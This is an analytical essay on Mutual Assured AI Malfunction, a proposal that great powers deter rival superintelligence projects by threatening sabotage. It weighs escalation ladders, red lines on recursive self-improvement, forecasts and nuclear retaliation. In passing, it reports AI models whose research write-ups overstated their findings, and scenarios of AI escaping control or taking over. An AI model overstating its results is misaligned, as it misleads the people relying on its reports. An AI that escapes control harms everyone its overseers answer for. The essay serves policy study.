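Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think great powers would fear a rival's superintelligence enough to sabotage the project building it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a government would sooner do this than live under its rival's domination. If every government expected such sabotage, none would dare to seek dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

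Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that governments will behave this way by default, and they recommend that governments make the resulting standoff safer. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt added that the United States must make its own threat clear to rivals.

### Why governments might attack

A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could keep inventing weapons faster than anyone could copy them. It might also be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because nobody would be strong enough to hold a dominant state to its word. Rivals would also be in danger if the developer lost control of its system, so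 they have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to go as planned.

MAIM's supporters also think AI projects are easy to attack. The most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. They thought fixing these weaknesses would take a developer a great deal of time and effort and slow its research.

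Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they estimated in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States, and thought it could probably steal an advanced model if it fell further behind. They also thought that nuclear powers could protect enough weapons to retaliate after an AI-assisted attack.

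A defender of MAIM replied in the comments under their article that a short delay can become a large gap once research speeds up. If AI researchers worked ten times as fast as human ones, a rival six months behind would be missing five years of research at human speed. So a small American lead today is weak evidence that the lead would stay small.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder in which governments would start with espionage, then move through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and other AI infrastructure. At the top are wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would shift the strategy from denial to punishment. MIRI notes that the ladder gives a rival chances to back down and lets an attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough.

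Recursive self-improvement, or an "intelligence recursion", is the main example of a red line. Only fully autonomous research would cross it, so AI systems that merely help human researchers would not.

To keep the standoff stable, governments would explain their escalation ladders to one another and keep discussing red lines as the technology changed. They would avoid hardening AI projects in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. They could also verify where advanced chips are and allow inspections of data centres, with AI doing some of the checking. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to a more reliable arrangement.

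*Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, which conflicts with leaving AI projects open to sabotage. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists out but vulnerable enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. This may be possible while states have much better hackers than terrorists do. It becomes harder if AI gives small groups some abilities that only states used to have.

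### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability. Under MAIM, a government's AI research alone can bring an attack, whereas MAD gives a rival no reason to fire on a government that attacks nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja call such attacks preemption, but most would be preventive and therefore harder to justify as self-defence. That may be why they argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war.

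Mazarr, who credits the nuclear peace to secure retaliation, objects that MAIM inverts its logic by turning first strikes into a standing policy.

A formula in Tan's paper shows how much secure retaliation does to discourage an attack. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to launch. It disarms the enemy with probability π, and otherwise brings retaliation that costs D. It is worth launching only if the prize exceeds

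(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I at 10 and D at 200, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 220. If better-protected enemy forces cut that chance to 10%, the prize must be worth more than 1,900. Tan sees no equivalent protection in a race to AGI, because the loser would be unable to retaliate. A government that shares this view will think its only chance to act is before the race ends.

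Hendrycks and Khoja reply by comparing MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say critics should not judge it as a form of retaliation. They made this comparison in September 2025, before the second and larger war with Iran, and it now supports the critics' case at least as much as the case for MAIM.

The reply from MAIM's proponents answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find all of them missing or uncertain in MAIM. For example, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see who fired, and the victim's forces would probably survive to fire back. But a state that disables a data centre in time has already carried out its threat, so it doesn't need forces that could survive a first strike. And a developer that expects sabotage may hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible.

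Attribution matters again if the sabotage is meant as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, if talks fail, early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a red line. A rival that blames an accident will miss the warning, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make it easier for one country's hackers to imitate another's. A government can admit responsibility to make its warning clear, but it then gives up the deniability that made covert sabotage attractive.

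Mazarr's objection that MAIM would make waiting dangerous is harder to answer than the complaint that it lacks a retaliatory force. The danger depends partly on what the sabotage destroys. If the United States wrecked a Chinese data centre, China could still sabotage American ones, so neither side would gain much protection by attacking first. But if the Chinese AI was also finding weaknesses in American networks or fixing those in China's own, wrecking it would reduce China's ability to hit back. Both governments would then gain an advantage by striking first.

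### MIRI's seven conditions

Any form of deterrence has to meet some basic conditions, whether or not it relies on retaliation. MIRI listed seven, based partly on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence, and concluded that MAIM in its current form is unlikely to be effective or stable. The verdicts in the table also take Hendrycks and Khoja's replies into account.

| Condition | Does MAIM meet it? |
|---|---|
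| The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Probably, but the line is very close to superintelligence |
| The threatener can monitor the red line | Doubtful without inspections |
| The threatener can communicate the red line clearly | In part |
| The rival believes the threatener is able to act | Yes for a delay, doubtful for a lasting halt |
| The rival believes the threatener is willing to act | Probably for covert sabotage, doubtful for missile strikes |
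| The threatened cost outweighs the possible gain | Doubtful if the only threat is sabotage |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Probably |

MIRI's main objection is that it is hard to tell when a rival has crossed a red line. AI systems tend to improve across the board, so a company that builds a better programming model has probably also built a better AI researcher, and can move towards a recursion without meaning to. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training it. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside, a difficulty Jason Ross Arnold also stresses in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

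Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. But they accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

The example of cyberattacks on infrastructure is only partly convincing. A foreign government loses little by staying well away from the American power grid, whereas an AI company would have to give up much of its ordinary progress to stay well away from a recursion. An ambiguous red line might therefore make a rival abandon harmless work, or lead it to assume that nobody will object to the next small step.

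MIRI also considers the plan for inspections circular. MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks the only solution might be to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which a rival would resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. They argue that governments will not hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one.

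Inspections may also become less useful as AGI seems to get closer, because little time is left to punish a state caught cheating. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds this in a model of two states that repeatedly choose whether to restrain their AI development, race openly or cheat in secret. Sabotage might suffer less from this problem than economic sanctions, which take longer to hurt, but only if the project is still vulnerable when inspectors report the cheating.

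The last condition in MIRI's list may favour MAIM. Leaders are often cautious, and may refuse to spend a fortune on a project that a rival will probably wreck, even if the potential gain is enormous. But they may be more afraid of losing the race than of wasting money. And because private companies do most of the work, a government may let them continue for fear that it would lose the lead by interfering.

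### Could sabotage stop an AI project?

An attack on a system in training may only delay its developer, because developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. If a laboratory saves its work every week and discovers the damage after three weeks, it loses about a month. Malicious software that destroys hardware could do more harm, but MIRI doubts that it would reach most of a large project's computers before someone noticed and switched them off. Even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges at Natanz intact.

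Bombing could destroy whole data centres, but the developer might rebuild them or move its work elsewhere. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to have fewer targets in mind, since only a small number of sites can train the most advanced systems. Destroying the largest sites might well interrupt a recursion, but to keep it from resuming, the attacker would also have to disable every other site that could take over the work.

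The supply of advanced chips may be more vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block it for months or years. That would make it harder to replace a ruined data centre, although the developer could still use any surviving chips.

Even a successful attack may not hold AI back for long. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that algorithms and hardware can improve without large clusters of computers in one place, and that these improvements might eventually let a developer reach the same capabilities without a huge data centre. The paper therefore argues that deterrence might slow the most advanced projects for a while, but that it is implausible that it could halt AI progress permanently.

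They also expect AI projects to become harder to hack, partly because developers could use many AI systems to find and fix flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a government that wanted to uphold MAIM would have only missiles left. It might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous system was being trained there.

A rival might also make an AI system unusable without destroying it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney suggests that China might secretly tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States afraid to use it for military purposes. This could delay American dominance, but it would not reduce the danger that the system might escape human control.

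These points make a delay of some months much more plausible than a halt. A delay could be enough to give diplomats time to negotiate or let a trailing country catch up. But Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to restrain rivals for years, and nobody has shown that sabotage short of open war could do that.

### The trouble with a doubtful threat

A rival will carry on if it does not believe the threat, and it has some reason to doubt it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation could deter a MAIM attack. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

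Suppose China rates domination by the United States as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. It is considering an attack that would have an 80% chance of preventing domination and a 4% chance of starting a nuclear war. The expected loss from war is 40, so the attack is worthwhile only if China is more than 50% sure that it would otherwise be dominated. If the chance of nuclear war is 10%, the expected loss is 100, and the attack is not worthwhile even if China is certain that it would otherwise be dominated.

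Wildeford and Delaney add that most people regard training an AI system as a normal activity and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also point out that a government would not need to begin with missiles, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military hackers prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low.

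The proposal is probably right about espionage and minor sabotage, which rivals already practise against each other. But these attacks, while the most believable as threats, are also the least likely to stop a rival's project.

### The trouble with a convincing threat

A rival that believes the threat may hurry or hide its work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), was published in the same month as *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expected each side to watch the other obsessively because neither could tell when the other's AI had become dangerous. Mazarr later repeated their warning that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

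Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States might resist a MAIM threat from China by hardening its AI projects, concealing their progress and committing itself to massive retaliation for any attack. They admit that this would be risky, but do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreement on red lines. A defender of MAIM agreed in the comments that threatening all-out retaliation was a plausible but destabilising way to protect an AI project.

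Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening would itself slow the rival down by diverting money and effort from research. If the rival kept hardening its project and refused to negotiate even after milder attacks, they say, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

The first part of this reply is reasonable, but the second is dangerous. A country might protect its data centres because it wants to dominate the world, or because foreigners keep sabotaging them. It would also want to keep out criminals and terrorists. Mazarr recommends protecting AI infrastructure for much the same reason that Cold War strategists wanted both sides' missiles protected. A government that treats protection as proof of hostility is likely to attack some countries that are acting only out of fear.

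### What a country gains by stopping

Rehman and his co-authors also argued that even a believable threat might not deter a country. They pointed out that a country's loss is "essentially the same" whether it stops its AI programme or suffers a MAIM attack, because the programme ends either way. If the country keeps going, it at least has some chance of success.

How far this is true depends on what the red line forbids. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a country, its existing AI industry is worth 30, and sabotage has an 80% chance of destroying both. If the red line forbids only a recursion, a country that complies keeps its industry, worth 30. If it races, it has a 20% chance of ending up with 130, worth 26 on average, so complying is better. But if complying means giving up the whole industry, the country is left with nothing, and racing is better.

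Even the narrow red line fails to deter racing if sabotage is less reliable. If sabotage has a 70% chance of success, racing is worth 39 on average, and the country does better to race.

These numbers leave out what the other side does. A country that stops while its rival continues may lose far more than its AI industry. Complying is much more attractive if both countries stop, and Delaney thinks a Chinese government frightened enough to attack American AI would probably agree to limit its own.

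The RAND objection is a particular problem for MIRI's preferred alternative. Because a recursion leaves so little time to react, MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to monitor and to deny to a rival. But countries would have to give up more of AI's ordinary benefits to comply, so they would need a stronger reason. MIRI suggests studying how to combine threats with inducements, such as credible assurances that countries will share the benefits of AI.

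Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if a rival refuses to stop. If governments reserve their most serious threats for especially dangerous work, such as a recursion, the rival may turn to safer methods. That seems plausible if the safer methods are only slightly slower. A government that thinks a recursion is its only chance of winning will be less interested in them.

### Which dangers come from the threat

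Hendrycks and Khoja think many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to superintelligence. They accept that poor intelligence or a sudden breakthrough could lead to a mistaken attack, but argue that this could also happen without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose open war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

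MAIM's proponents are right about several of the dangers. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, governments would fear domination and misjudge each other's progress, and a developer in a hurry might lose control of its system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also think a race would increase the risk of nuclear escalation, but they cannot say whether deterrence or racing would increase it more.

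They are also unsure how deterrence would affect the safety of AI systems. Deterrence could give researchers more time to learn how to control these systems. But governments in a standoff might want AI systems that helped them prevail over a powerful enemy, and systems built for that purpose might be more inclined to seek power.

Other dangers, such as added haste and the difficulty of telling a warning from a crippling attack, do come from threatening a first strike. Governments also faced them over half-built nuclear plants. MAIM's supporters also ask countries to leave their projects exposed, which an agreement that relied only on inspections and sanctions would not require.

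How much these dangers count against MAIM depends on whether governments would sabotage each other even without it. If they would, agreeing on red lines and an escalation ladder could make the attacks less dangerous. Otherwise, announcing a threat could create the danger it is meant to control.

In an invented example, the chance of war without MAIM is 20% if governments would sabotage each other anyway, and 2% if they would leave each other alone. With MAIM, it is 10% in either case. MAIM then makes war less likely overall only if the chance that governments would turn to sabotage without it is above about 44%.

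Delaney's estimates happen to fall close to that figure. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more. But the second estimate already includes a delay that long, so the first two alone put the chance at 42%, even if the United States never backs down.

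These are one specialist's guesses, and Mazarr's would presumably be lower. He saw no sign that either government was yet thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. An American threat to sabotage Chinese data centres could change that by giving Beijing a reason to fear an attack even if it was not worried about superintelligence.

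## How the countdown would run for a self-improving AI

Leaders will feel pressure to attack a rival's AI before a deadline only if they believe the deadline exists. Nuclear planners knew what a finished bomb could do, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, so a government would have to act on forecasts and on guesses about a rival's laboratories.

### What leaders would have to believe

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* when AGI might tempt a state into war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four main variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. "Conflict" here includes a rival becoming strong enough to make excessive demands without fighting.

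The pressure to attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first country will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a trailing state can hope to catch up.

Suppose a leader's country would lose 100 if a rival dominated it, and 20 by attacking. To decide whether to attack, the leader multiplies three probabilities: that AGI would give the rival a lasting advantage, that the rival would use it against the country, and that the attack would prevent this. If each is 50%, the attack averts an expected loss of 12.5, which is less than the 20 lost by attacking. At 60% each, it averts 21.6, and the leader attacks. If fear of a wider war raises the expected loss from attacking to 50, each probability has to reach about 80%.

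Burdette and Demelash concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusion.

A state with AGI can be more willing to attack than a state without it, even though the state without it has more to fear. The state with AGI has seen what the technology can do, and may have used it to build cyberweapons that make an attack more reliable and reduce its own losses from an attack. Suppose it is 95% sure that AGI brings a lasting advantage, gives an attack an 80% chance of working and expects to lose only 15 by attacking. It would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance that a second AGI power would turn on it. A trailing state that put the chances of a lasting advantage and a successful attack at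 50% each, and expected to lose 20, would have to be more than 80% sure that its rival would turn on it.

A trailing state that follows this reasoning has another reason to act early, since the winner might attack its laboratories later anyway.

A RAND paper summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. Uncertainty probably restrains leaders who would otherwise be sure of the danger and alarms those who would otherwise dismiss it.

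Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that government advisers could make an attack more likely by explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become, but that keeping leaders uninformed also seems reckless.

By late 2026 it was hardly possible to stay silent about self-improving AI. In a piece titled *2027*, the blogger therandomarchivist collected remarks by Google's leaders. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that he expected this to speed up Google's work further over the next twelve months.

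According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1*, as of July more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter warning that they were close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to find ways to pace that automation. Foreign intelligence services can read such statements too. These statements are good evidence of what people in the industry believe, although executives also have reasons to impress investors, but they are much weaker evidence of what presidents believe.

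### Seeing a rival's progress

A government that believes in the countdown still has to work out how much time is left. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that the United States and China would both find this difficult. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data are harder to see and may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones. Senior American officials said it had surprised them.

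A government can also see danger where there is none. In Arnold's example, American analysts notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. The rival is 90% likely to make a huge purchase of chips if it is close, and 40% likely if it is simply expanding its ordinary AI business. After seeing the purchase, analysts should put the chance that the rival is close at only 20%.

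Miles Brundage is more hopeful about measuring computing power. Companies and countries can already make informed estimates of how much others have, because the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres use a great deal of energy. But a country can run a data centre on another's territory, and knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are used for.

The number of laboratories makes a rival's progress harder to track. Arnold counted at least a dozen in the United States developing advanced models, some spread over several sites. He thought spying was easier for China, because American security was lax and the United States is an open society. Chinese firms publish many of their models, which reveals something about their progress, but their laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. If he is right, Washington is more likely than Beijing to misjudge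 how much time it has.

Spying on a rival for reassurance can also look like theft, because an agent who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may learn how to build it too. The rival has good reason to catch such agents, and perhaps to feed them false reports of slow progress.

Even with a company's cooperation, progress is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated from inside Anthropic that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. At the low end, a year of progress at the old pace takes about nine months, and at the high end it takes four. A foreign agency would presumably estimate progress less accurately. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify a war.

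Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it believes superintelligence is close, and so tries to attack first. As with other sabotage of AI, rushing to attack first would make sense only if doing so reduced the victim's ability to hit back.

### Days, months or years

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. No government could detect that, confirm it and attack in time. A government that expected a fast takeoff would have to either strike a laboratory before the takeoff began, when the laboratory had not yet done anything alarming, or give up on sabotage and concentrate on protecting its own forces.

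If self-improvement took many years, rivals would have time to check their intelligence reports and catch up. They could also bargain over each small shift in power, as in Fearon's model.

A process lasting months may be the most dangerous, because a rival would have time to attack but perhaps not to investigate first, and it could not count on a second chance. Hendrycks expects roughly this speed.

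The disagreement about speed is partly about computers. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI would advance if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. They think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want more experiments.

Adding a million AI researchers would not add the computers they need to test their ideas. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run and the rest on thinking and programming. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, five years of work would still take two and a half. If waiting took up only a tenth of the time, the same work would take six months. AI researchers might speed up the process further by finding ways to learn more from smaller experiments.

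A new superintelligence would also take time to change the balance of power. According to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which may sometimes be unworkable. Similarly, Fearon argues that an AI might design a superb swarm of drones, but the state would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details and train its forces to use the drones.

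These delays could give a rival more time to act after the AI's self-improvement than during it. They would be much shorter for cyberweapons, which need no factories. The target would also be harder to attack by then, because the AI could be helping to defend it.

### Forecasts that move by years

The AI Futures Project, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that produced the *AI 2027* scenario, has tried to forecast when this would happen. Its dates have moved a long way in both directions. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported the group's switch to later dates at the end of 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) began the move back to earlier ones. The group's latest forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

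| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates coding in 2027, and superintelligence follows later that year |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence arrives in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

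They define a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. In November they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

A government that planned to strike in the last year before superintelligence would have chosen 2033 based on the December 2025 forecast. Eleven months later, it might have thought it had to act almost immediately. Real governments would not rely on one group's forecasts, but their own analysts face the same evidence.

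The latest change came mainly from METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a pace 1.7 times the historical one. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November 2026.

Several of their methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods start from the same recent acceleration or from what Anthropic reports about its own work. If the true acceleration is nearer the bottom of METR's range, several of the forecasts would be too early.

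Other specialists read the same evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and recommends preparing both for that and for a longer wait. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. In 2025, by contrast, Sarah Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, though she expected partial versions sooner.

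### How far AI has automated its own research

The results of experiments on whole research projects are less dramatic than the forecasts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique, which teaches an AI system from its own earlier mistakes. They could design and run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

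OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human technique's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated their findings. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern in two case studies. AI agents do well on research tasks with an easily checked answer but have not yet managed open-ended research.

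These results are compatible with METR's. An AI that writes code, runs experiments and improves a known method can save a laboratory a lot of time while people still supply the important ideas. Epoch's test also covers only one invention, and newer models have since appeared. Together, the two findings suggest that research has sped up considerably before becoming autonomous, which would make the start of a recursion harder to identify. A foreign government would see faster progress whether or not the research was autonomous. Because MAIM's main red line forbids only fully autonomous research, the government would have to judge how much the human researchers were still contributing.

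If a leading laboratory speeds up to 1.7 times its old pace and its rival does not, its lead grows each year by more than eight months of progress at the old pace. But the rival could narrow the gap by theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method for training it, and maybe the model itself. A trailing government may prefer theft to sabotage, because theft gives it the technology and need not start a war. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

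Running a stolen model still takes computers, and Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on countries that trail the United States. If China had a tenth of America's computing capacity and ran the same model equally efficiently, it could run one copy for every ten American ones, so theft alone would not let it do as much automated AI research. If the Chinese government expected this gap to last, it would have more reason to fear American progress. It might also conclude that its own programme could not win, and prefer an agreement.

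### Nuclear retaliation after AGI

The countdown is frightening only if it ends in something terrible. Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, however rich or well armed the state became. To escape retaliation, the state would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, and hit them all at about the same time. If a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 37%. Even at 99.9% each, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one survives. Nobody could rehearse the operation on a real enemy, so an attacker could not know whether its success rate was 99.9% or 95%.

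The victim could also make the attacker's problem harder with decoys or random movements. Fearon suggests that nuclear powers could hide submarines in large lakes, beyond the reach of ordinary anti-submarine forces. Faced with a perfect missile defence, they could restore their ability to retaliate by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country along drug-trafficking routes, though this would not be reassuring.

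The calculation for 100 launchers assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders might disable all of them at once, which is why those who disagree with Fearon worry about it. Fearon proposes disconnecting nuclear systems from other networks more rigorously and relying on codes kept on paper. He also thinks such an attack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

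North Korea is Fearon's main example of what nuclear weapons can do for a weak state. The United States has a much larger economy and thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling, where the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a much stronger one.

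In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also say they expect nuclear retaliation to remain possible as AI advances. They accept that the stakes are enormous if they are wrong, because a state that could escape retaliation might be able to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think superintelligence might well achieve this. They can reply to Fearon that he lists countermeasures people can think of today, while a superintelligence would look for weaknesses nobody has thought of. This is possible but very hard to test, and Fearon points out that no policy makes sense if AGI may do anything the laws of physics allow.

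A better objection is that some of Fearon's countermeasures may not be ready in time if AI improves greatly within months, because nuclear powers take years to build new submarines and missiles. He accepts that how quickly states respond will depend on politics and organisation. A small or poorly protected arsenal would be in the most danger. His argument is therefore strongest if AI advances slowly or if states start protecting their forces well before they need to.

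Fearon is also writing mainly about national survival. He thinks AGI could improve the targeting of ordinary missiles and help a state seize less vital territory, as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Losing such territory would be serious, but much less so than being conquered. In the example with three beliefs, if the loss is 30 instead of 100, each belief must reach about 87%, instead of about 58%, before a leader attacks.

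Nuclear weapons offer no such reassurance if the developer loses control of its AI, because there may be no government to deter. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to ensure that an AI with superhuman research ability shares human aims. A government that agrees with them has a reason to stop its own project as well as its rival's.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether reaching AGI quickly would help (Kreps and colleagues). Kreps thinks the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states don't know what their rivals can do or what they intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten that period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret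 a blockade or sanctions, and might make fewer mistakes.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Developers in a hurry cut corners, and the leading companies state in their own policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies once held back some models for many months before release, but by 2025 the external tests they described typically lasted days or weeks. He also notes that the superpowers took a long time to develop the ideas and habits that steadied nuclear deterrence. AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, before governments have worked out how to respond.

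Shortening a dangerous period lowers the total risk only if rushing does not raise the yearly risk too much. If the chance of war is 2% a year for 15 years, the total chance is about 26%. If a race reaches AGI in three years and the chance of war is 5% a year during the race, the total falls to about 14%. At 12% a year, it rises to about 32%. The faster race is safer only if it multiplies the yearly risk by less than about five. This calculation leaves out accidents with AI itself, which are much of Brundage's concern, and any danger that continues after AGI arrives.

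Kreps's case also depends on openness. She assumes that governments and leading companies can follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of computing. She admits that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. Without this openness, states in a fast race would be acting hastily and under the uncertainty she wants to remove.

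Developments in 2026 fit Brundage's view better. Research has accelerated, and the upper end of METR's estimate of the pace at one cooperative company is more than twice the lower end. Kreps may still be right that a long, secretive race would be worse than a short, open one, but no one has made arrangements for an open race.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

CNAS imagined a world in which AGI was imminent or already existed, without trying to predict when it would arrive. It divided the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, or both have it. A rival would feel the most time pressure in the second phase. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, and a government might then not know which phase it was in.

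The CNAS study discusses military strikes on Chinese data centres as an extreme option to consider if China made a surprise breakthrough, including strikes before the breakthrough was complete. But none of the nine recommendations in its summary is to attack China. The closest is a call to rehearse an American intervention. The study also recommends better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the abilities of the most advanced systems. Considering strikes in an imagined emergency is far from adopting them as policy, but a foreign government cannot easily tell how seriously Washington takes the idea.

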